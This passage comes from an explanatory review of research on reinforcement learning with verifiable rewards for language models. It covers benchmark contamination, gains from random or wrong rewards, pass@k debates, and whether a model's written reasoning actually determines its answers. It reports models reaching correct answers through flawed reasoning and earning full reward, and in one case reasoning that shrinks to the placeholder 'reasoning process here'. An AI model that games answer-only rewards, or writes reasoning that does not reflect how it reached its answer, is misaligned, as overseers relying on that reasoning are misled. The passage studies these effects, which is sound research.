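A second kind of test involved strengthening or weakening individual neurons while the model was answering. Weakening ten neurons in layer 18 lowered accuracy on the contaminated benchmarks by 3.8 points, and strengthening them raised it by 4.4. There was no consistent effect on LiveMathBench, which has newer problems. The selection favoured neurons that promote tokens from the correct answer, so some effect in this direction would be likely even without memorisation, but this does not explain why the effect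 was not consistent on LiveMathBench.

The last test is the most informative about how much memory contributes. The researchers trained a detector to recognise leaked questions from the signals in layer 19, and halved the activity of 50 neurons only when it flagged a question. Of 128 MATH-500 problems that the model had newly learned to solve, the detector flagged 79, and the intervention made the model fail on 19, which lowered accuracy on the 128 from 100% to 85.16%. The detector flagged nothing in AIME 2025 or LiveMathBench, so those scores could not change. The test therefore links about 15% of the newly solved problems to the proposed shortcut. The true share may be higher, because the neurons remained partly active, or lower, because the intervention may also have disturbed ordinary reasoning.

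The paper also reports that scores on LiveMathBench rose slightly during training, and that the model improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, wrong or random. The researchers attribute this to better answer formatting and to abilities the model already had, since it could not have memorised the problems.

### Gains that memory cannot explain

Some gains do not fit the contamination account. In experiments by Mao and colleagues, a few runs with coin-toss rewards improved greatly on newly generated word problems, which the model could not have memorised. Chen and colleagues point to the distilled Llama, which also improved with random rewards, and to the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which may have seen the same test problems but gained much less. The word problems are the stronger counterexample, because Chen and colleagues mention that both the distilled Llama's base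 model and the model it learned from show contamination on MATH-500. The audit found little sign of contamination in the base model, Llama 3.1 8B, so DeepSeek-R1's solutions are the more likely source.

Memorised problems are thus neither necessary nor sufficient for such gains. In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose that surprising results with inaccurate rewards depend more broadly on how well the model can already do the task, a condition they call model-task alignment. A model can be good at a test because of contamination or suitable pretraining. Gupta and Joshi regard the dispute as open, partly because the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models.

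Format, memory and ability do make different predictions, however, and these can be checked.

| Source of the gain | On problems newer than the model | With a better prompt or scoring program for the untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Answer format | Remains | Disappears |
| Memorised problems | Disappears | Shrinks, if the prompt also helps recall |
| New ability | Remains | Remains |

Shao and colleagues' gain from coin-toss rewards fails both tests, because it is about the size of the gain from a better prompt and little of it appears on AIME 2025. In the February 2026 revision of their abstract, they write that such gains "do not reflect genuine capability improvements". Correct rewards produce a larger gain than prompts do and have a clear advantage on AIME 2025. On fresh arithmetic problems, they also raised the model's performance above its best of 16 attempts.

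The results of Lv and colleagues are harder to interpret. MATH-500, AIME 2024 and GPQA all predate Qwen2.5, so memorised problems may have contributed to the score both before and after training. No run started from a prompt that suited the model, so a better prompt alone could have produced most of the rise from 5%. That leaves roughly 3 to 8 points for other causes. The phrase reward is at the lower end of that range and correct rewards at the upper end, but the differences between the runs are too small, and the peaks too noisy, to tell whether the flipped rewards taught the model any mathematics.

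## Reasoning style or correct reasoning

Lv and colleagues conclude from the success of the phrase reward that reinforcement learning mostly draws on what a model learned in pretraining, even when the rewards are correct. The phrase experiment shows only what a model can gain from phrase rewards, so their conclusion also requires assuming that two runs with similar scores have learned similar things.

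### Three separate claims

The argument is easier to judge if one separates three claims:

- A model can make a given gain on a benchmark without correct rewards.
- Training with correct rewards mainly brings out habits learned in pretraining.
- The trained model's reasoning is not reliably correct.

A hypothetical model solves 50 of 100 problems, runs out of space on 20, and lacks the right method for the other 30. A phrase reward might make its solutions more orderly, so that it solves 18 of the 20 it had not finished, for a score of 68. Correct rewards might help it solve only 10 of those 20 but also teach it methods that solve 10 of the other 30, for a score of 70. The scores are almost equal, but the model learns mathematics only with the correct rewards. So correct rewards may still teach a model something, even if they are unnecessary for the gain.

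In real training runs, the reasoning style also changes differently depending on the reward. In experiments by Shao and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B came to rely on code when trained with coin-toss rewards, but moved back towards reasoning in words when trained with rewards for correct answers.

Reasoning habits from pretraining can be sound, since a model may have read many careful proofs, but a correct answer key can reward bad reasoning. A model that simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both sixes gets the correct answer, 1/4, and earns the full reward. The reward discourages this method only when it fails on another question, as it does for 13/39.

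### Base models with many attempts

The best-known evidence that training brings out habits a model already had comes from training on correct rewards. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models trained this way with their base models, giving both many attempts at each problem. For mathematics they used Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 8B. The trained models did better with a single attempt, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On the MinervaMath benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine points at 128 attempts. Programming tasks and problems with diagrams showed the same pattern.

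For example, suppose a base model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 2% of the time, and training changes these rates to 95% and 0%. The average pass@1 rises from 16% to 47.5%. But with 256 attempts per problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model solves only the first.

Yue and colleagues found this kind of shift. After training, more problems had success rates near 100%, but more also had a rate of zero. On AIME 2024, the problems that the trained model could solve were almost a subset of those the base model could solve. By contrast, a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions solved considerably more problems than its base model at every number of attempts. Yue and colleagues conclude that imitating a stronger model can add new reasoning patterns, whereas current reinforcement learning only makes existing ones more frequent.

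They also measured the base model's perplexity on the trained model's solutions, and found it no higher than on the base model's own typical solutions. This is weaker evidence, because they used only two AIME problems and because perplexity averages over tokens. If the base model gives each of 1,000 tokens a probability of 99%, the perplexity is close to its minimum of 1, yet the model would write that exact solution only about once in 23,000 attempts. A new procedure made of familiar steps could therefore have low perplexity.

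Two later studies support the pattern. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* examines 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before training and right afterwards. The base model solved all of them within 64 attempts, and on average 23.5% of its attempts succeeded. However, GSM8K is too easy for this result to show much about problems that a base model hardly ever solves. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised the pass@1 of Qwen3-14B by 2.1 points and lowered its pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. On a 30-problem test, the size of AIME, that drop would be a single problem, from 20 solved to 19.

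### What pass@k can hide

One objection to pass@k is that it counts lucky guesses. On an AIME problem, 1,024 blind guesses would include the right answer about 64% of the time. Models don't guess uniformly, but many attempts still give them many chances to reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. Yue and colleagues checked for this by reading solutions to the hardest problems. Of 25 GSM8K problems that the base model solved in less than 5% of its attempts, 24 had at least one correct chain of reasoning. On AIME 2024, the figure was five out of six, excluding one unclear case. Their programming results are also hard to explain by guessing, because a program has to pass every test.

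It is also hard to define when a base model cannot solve a problem. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) separates capability expansion, where the trained model solves a problem that the base model cannot solve in any number of attempts, from efficiency improvement, where both can solve it but the trained model succeeds more often. Taken literally, this definition leaves almost no room for expansion, because a language model gives every token some probability and, with unrestricted sampling, could eventually write any solution that fits within the length limit. The useful test is whether the base model finds a solution in a realistic number of attempts, and the result depends on the number chosen.

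Pass@k can also fall while a model learns to solve new problems. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, point out that a problem solved in one of eight rollouts has an estimated pass@256 of

$$1 - (7/8)^{256} \approx 1 - 1.4 \times 10^{-15}$$

More training on that problem can't raise its pass@256, but it can make the model's solutions less varied and so worsen performance on other problems. Most updates in ordinary training go to such problems. In their run with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the average pass@1 on two hard benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% between the fifth and the twentieth pass through the data, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

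Chen, Zheng and colleagues then followed the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, but more problems that had been solvable no longer were, so the total fell. Some of these changes must be due to chance, since a model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average has a 60% chance of failing it 256 times in a row. When they trained only on problems with no success in eight rollouts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

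It is less certain that the model learned new mathematics in that experiment. Unlike GRPO, the training does not subtract the group's average reward, so it still updates the model when all eight rollouts fail. With no correct solution to reinforce, however, it can only make the wrong attempts less likely, which could help simply by spreading the model's attempts more widely. The full method, which favours problems that the model rarely solves, raised pass@256 on AIME 2025 by 10 points, or three problems, but stayed within half a point of the base model on the other three benchmarks. These results don't show that the model learned much, though they do make a falling pass@k poor evidence that a model has learned nothing.

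Zhu and Kang found higher pass@k after training on clean labels. This need not contradict Yue and colleagues, whose base models overtook the trained ones only after tens or hundreds of attempts. Two of Zhu and Kang's tests, AIME 2025 and AMC 2024, appeared after the last update to their base model, so memorised answers are unlikely to explain the advantage of clean labels there. *Reasoning or Memorization?* also found gains from correct rewards on fresh arithmetic problems, which memorisation is similarly unlikely to explain.

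### New procedures from correct answers

Telling whether a skill is new requires knowing what the model learned before. So in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) pretrained a small model from scratch on an artificial language with 20 symbols. Its rules replace a short string with a single symbol or the reverse. For example, one rule might turn "ae" into "c" and another "bc" into "a". The training data consisted of long sequences in which each step applied one rule.

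The model was then trained with reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for reducing a long string to the right symbol. The harder problems needed more single steps than would fit in the 256-token output limit, so to solve them the model had to combine rules, for instance by turning "bae" directly into "a". Its pretraining data contained no steps that combined rules.

On the two hardest of five levels, the pretrained model solved no problems in 1,024 attempts each. After training, it could solve such problems within 16 attempts. Combined steps became common only after about 5,000 training iterations and overtook single steps at around 12,500. The reward did not check whether each step was valid, but most of the shortcuts the model came to use were valid.

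Abdulsalam and colleagues explain this by the comparison within each GRPO group. Suppose n of G outputs succeed, and a certain shortcut appears in k⁺ of the successes and k⁻ of the failures. Training then reinforces the shortcut in proportion to

$$\frac{k^+}{n} - \frac{k^-}{G-n}$$

If an invalid shortcut appears in two of four successes and nine of twelve failures, its rate among successes minus its rate among failures is 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25, so GRPO makes it less likely. Imitating the successful outputs would copy the shortcut from half of them. In the experiment, a model trained by imitation improved faster at first but soon levelled off and kept producing many invalid shortcuts.

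Combined steps emerged only when the pretraining data contained runs of several reductions. The same number of reductions scattered among other steps was not enough. The model had learned the component steps in pretraining, and reinforcement learning combined them into a procedure it had almost never used.

The same effect appeared in Qwen3-4B in a second experiment. The researchers taught it to simplify logic circuits one gate at a time, then rewarded correct final answers. Before this reinforcement learning, it solved 39 of 40 circuits that fitted within the output limit but rarely solved longer ones, even in 1,024 attempts. Afterwards, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 circuits at four increasing levels of difficulty, with 16 attempts each. In seven of nine circuits, it also correctly applied a simplification that training had never required.

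The output limit makes these results look more dramatic than they are, because with more space the earlier model might have solved many of the longer circuits one gate at a time. Reinforcement learning added a shorter method. But that method is reusable and a real skill, so the claim that such training only selects among complete solutions the model already produces is too strong.

There is less evidence about longer training on ordinary mathematics. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* reports that 2,000 further steps after an apparent plateau raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8% under lenient scoring. Better formatting is unlikely to explain the gain, but the model may only have become more reliable on problems it could already solve. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) calls the debate unresolved, but describes a consensus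 that training sharpens what a base model can already do and may produce new behaviour on problems at the edge of its ability. Both sets of findings fit this description, since Yue and colleagues studied familiar kinds of problems and Abdulsalam and colleagues designed tasks that the old method could not finish.

### Scoring the reasoning as well as the answer

Neither pass@1 nor pass@k shows whether a correct answer came from correct reasoning. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, therefore proposed CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer are right. (CoT stands for chain of thought, the written reasoning.) If D of G sampled solutions meet this condition, the measure is

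$$1 - \binom{G-D}{K}\Big/\binom{G}{K}$$

For example, suppose a model gives the right answer in four of 16 solutions, but only one of the four has sound reasoning. Its pass@4 is 73%, while its CoT-Pass@4 is 25%.

Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version that other researchers had trained on correct rewards. The base model again caught up on ordinary pass@K, but the trained model kept a clear lead on CoT-Pass@K for AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at up to 1,024 attempts. The gap was larger on AIME 2025, which is newer than the base model. It was smaller on MATH-500 and AMC, where the base model soon found correct solutions. The trained model showed no improvement on MinervaMath, perhaps because that benchmark includes many physics problems and the model had been trained only on mathematics with whole-number answers.

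Reading so many solutions by hand was impractical, so an 8-billion-parameter model judged the reasoning. It judged each solution several times, and the AIME result held whether the researchers required one favourable verdict, a majority or all of them. Repeating the verdicts reduces random errors but does not correct a consistent preference. The judge had learned from DeepSeek-R1's long solutions, so it may have favoured the trained model's detailed style over terse but valid solutions. Wen and colleagues also inspected many cases by hand and found that the base model often reached correct answers through flawed reasoning. Yue and colleagues read AIME 2024 solutions themselves and reached a more favourable view of a base model, but they covered only a handful of problems.

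Wen and colleagues also offer a theorem about why rewarding answers should improve reasoning. Let α be the probability that correct reasoning leads to a correct answer, β the same probability for flawed reasoning, and q the share of solutions with correct reasoning. In large groups, the average GRPO advantages are

$$\frac{(1-q)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{-q\,(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

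for correct and flawed reasoning, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. With α = 0.9, β = 0.3 and q = 0.2, they come to about +0.97 and −0.24. Correct reasoning gains ground whenever it leads to the right answer more often than flawed reasoning does.

That condition usually holds, but Wen and colleagues acknowledge exceptions in which a biased shortcut gives the right answer by chance. The theorem also describes only an average. In the example, three in ten flawed solutions still reach the right answer and receive a positive advantage. The theorem applies equally to a model that learns new methods and to one that uses its existing sound methods more often, so it can't show whether training brings out methods the model already had.

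The researchers then repeated the training of the 32-billion-parameter model and tracked its reasoning over time. Among solutions with correct answers, the share with correct reasoning rose from the first steps. But after 180 steps, when the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, a substantial share of its solutions to them still contained flaws. This suggests that rewarding correct answers improved the model's reasoning but did not make it reliable.

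### Does the answer depend on the written reasoning?

A solution can be correct at every step and still not show how the model reached its answer. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) studied models trained with uncorrupted rewards. They tested whether the written reasoning affects the model's answer, and whether a reader could recover the answer from the reasoning alone.

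For the effect on the answer, they cut the reasoning off after each token and had the model answer immediately. Let p_k be the probability that the model gives its eventual answer after the first k tokens of reasoning, and p_T the probability after all T tokens. The Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR) is

$$\mathrm{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \mathrm{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Here each distribution has two outcomes, giving that answer or not. If the model is already sure of its answer before it starts reasoning, CIR is close to 0. If the probability is 5% for the first half of the reasoning and 95% from then on, CIR is about 0.36 (with logarithms to base 2).

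For the second question, they deleted the final answer from the reasoning and gave the rest to a separate model, GPT-4o mini, once with the original question and once without it. The Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR) is 1 if GPT-4o mini gives the same answer both times and 0 otherwise. Using GPT-4.1 mini instead gave nearly identical results.

Yu and colleagues used GRPO to train a separate copy of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on each of 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of automatically generated puzzles and exercises. Each copy was trained on 20,000 examples. CIR fell in 19 tasks and SR in 17. In 18 tasks, CIR ended below 0.1, which means the model's answer was practically fixed before it wrote any reasoning.

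In one task, the model had to apply a series of operations to a grid of numbers. Its accuracy improved, but its reasoning shrank to a general plan without intermediate grids. By the end of training on a number puzzle called futoshiki, Llama-3.2-3B's entire reasoning was "reasoning process here", the placeholder text from the prompt.

To check whether the models needed their reasoning, the researchers trained them again with instructions to answer directly. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, the models that wrote out their reasoning were on average 5.3 points less accurate than those that answered directly. On the remaining tasks, the models that reasoned were 18 points more accurate. The models had thus lost useful reasoning during training mainly on tasks they could do without it.

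Larger gains in accuracy came with larger gains in SR, but not reliably with gains in CIR. SR fell in 63% of the tasks where accuracy rose by less than 50 points. Competition mathematics was an exception. On the hardest level of the MATH dataset, accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51, and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. The results on puzzles therefore don't show that reasoning on MATH-500 doesn't contribute to the answers.

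Both measures can be misleading. A model that finds the answer early and spends the rest of its output checking it gets a low CIR, even if the early part was essential. SR can be low because the reasoning refers to numbers in the question without repeating them, even though a human reader who has the question could follow it. More importantly, neither measure tests whether the steps are valid, so high scores don't show that the reasoning is correct. A clearly written solution with an arithmetic mistake can score well on both. Low scores are still good evidence that the written reasoning is not a dependable account.

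### Two remedies

Yu and colleagues found two ways to improve the reasoning. The first was to train the model briefly on worked solutions before reinforcement learning. For eight tasks with especially poor scores, they had OpenAI's o3-mini write solutions as if teaching a student, then trained the model to imitate the reasoning but not the final answers. The table shows approximate values at the end of the reinforcement learning that followed.

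| Worked solutions | CIR | SR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | Below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy also rose, from about 30% without worked solutions to between 50% and 63% with the larger sets. Going from 64 to 512 solutions made the reasoning easier to follow but did not increase its effect on the answer.

Rahman and colleagues reached a similar conclusion on a larger scale. Before reinforcement learning, they trained Llama-3.2-3B on solutions to 43,500 mathematics problems. Solutions with explicit reasoning helped the model learn from scarce or unreliable rewards, but the final solutions alone mostly did not.

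The second remedy needs no worked solutions. Yu and colleagues added SR or CIR to the reward for a correct answer. Rewarding either one usually improved both, and accuracy stayed about the same. To check that the model was not just copying the question into its reasoning, they also used a stricter version of SR that removes paraphrases of the question, and the improvement remained. The added reward did not reliably raise accuracy on tasks that the model could hardly solve. Like the phrase reward, the added reward encourages a property of the text, but the model must still answer correctly to earn the full reward.

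### Where expert labels matter

Cheap labels are most likely to be good enough when their errors are scattered, because a typing error such as 412 for 421 usually gives an inactive label. If another language model writes the labels, it may make the same mistakes as the model being trained, and the trained model then learns those mistakes.

Suppose a budget buys either 500 expert labels or 5,000 cheap ones of which 20% are wrong. The cheap set contains 4,000 correct labels, so it may well be the better purchase if the errors are scattered and the model already solves many of the questions some of the time. But Rahman and colleagues found that a well-prepared model may need only a handful of problems, and in that case accuracy matters more than extra labels.

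Training without labels is riskier. When Rahman and colleagues rewarded models for their own confidence, performance eventually collapsed in every setting. Rewarding agreement with the majority answer helped only a model with extra mathematical pretraining.

Experts are most useful where errors follow a pattern that the model can learn. They can start with questions where most rollouts agree on an answer that the key rejects, since either the key or the model must be wrong. This would miss wrong labels that match the model's common mistakes, so they should also check a random sample. If they find no errors in 300 randomly chosen labels, the true error rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence. They should also read some rewarded outputs, because a checker that accepts one kind of wrong answer can do lasting damage even when the answer key is perfect.

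If a doctor or an auditor will rely on the model's written reasoning, even a flawless answer key is not enough, as the experiments of Yu and colleagues show. Experts then have to check the steps or write worked solutions for the model to learn from. The results with 64 solutions suggest that a modest number can help, although a language model wrote those solutions and they covered simple puzzles.

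A rising benchmark score can't replace such checks, because scores also rise under faulty rewards. Suppose, for illustration, that the score rises in 95% of runs with a sound reward and in 80% of runs with a faulty one. Someone who initially thought there was a 50% chance that the reward was sound should raise that estimate to only 54% after seeing the score rise. Comparing the results with those from a format reward is more informative, especially on problems released after the model.

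### Larger models and longer training

Most of these experiments used models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and at most a few hundred training steps. Some findings extend to larger models. Yue and colleagues and Wen and colleagues tested models with 32 billion parameters, and Zhu and Kang found that errors in database queries harmed models with up to 685 billion.

In a model of any size, flipping rewards at random with probability p leaves a signal proportional to 1 − 2p. A reward for the final answer is also the same whether the solution was sound or lucky, and similar scores don't prove similar learning, whatever the model's size. But nothing suggests that 40% flipped rewards, 70% wrong labels or 64 worked solutions would have the same effect on a current large model, which starts out far more capable and trains for longer on many kinds of tasks.

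Larger models may write better reasoning. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, the 1.5-billion-parameter model ended with low CIR and SR on most tasks, whereas the 7-billion-parameter model's SR generally rose. But a larger model can also solve more tasks without written reasoning, and on those its reasoning could again play no part in reaching the answer. Whether a model relies on its reasoning probably depends on how hard the task is for that model, which would explain why the small models kept their reasoning on difficult mathematics.

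The greatest weakness of the argument that training only brings out old habits is its reliance on short runs. In the artificial language of Abdulsalam and colleagues, the new procedures became common after thousands of iterations. Training steps in such a small model aren't equivalent to steps in a large one, but a run that stops once its benchmark score levels off could easily miss a skill that takes longer to form. The experiments with small models therefore show what short training on familiar problems tends to do, but they don't establish a limit on what larger models can learn from correct rewards.
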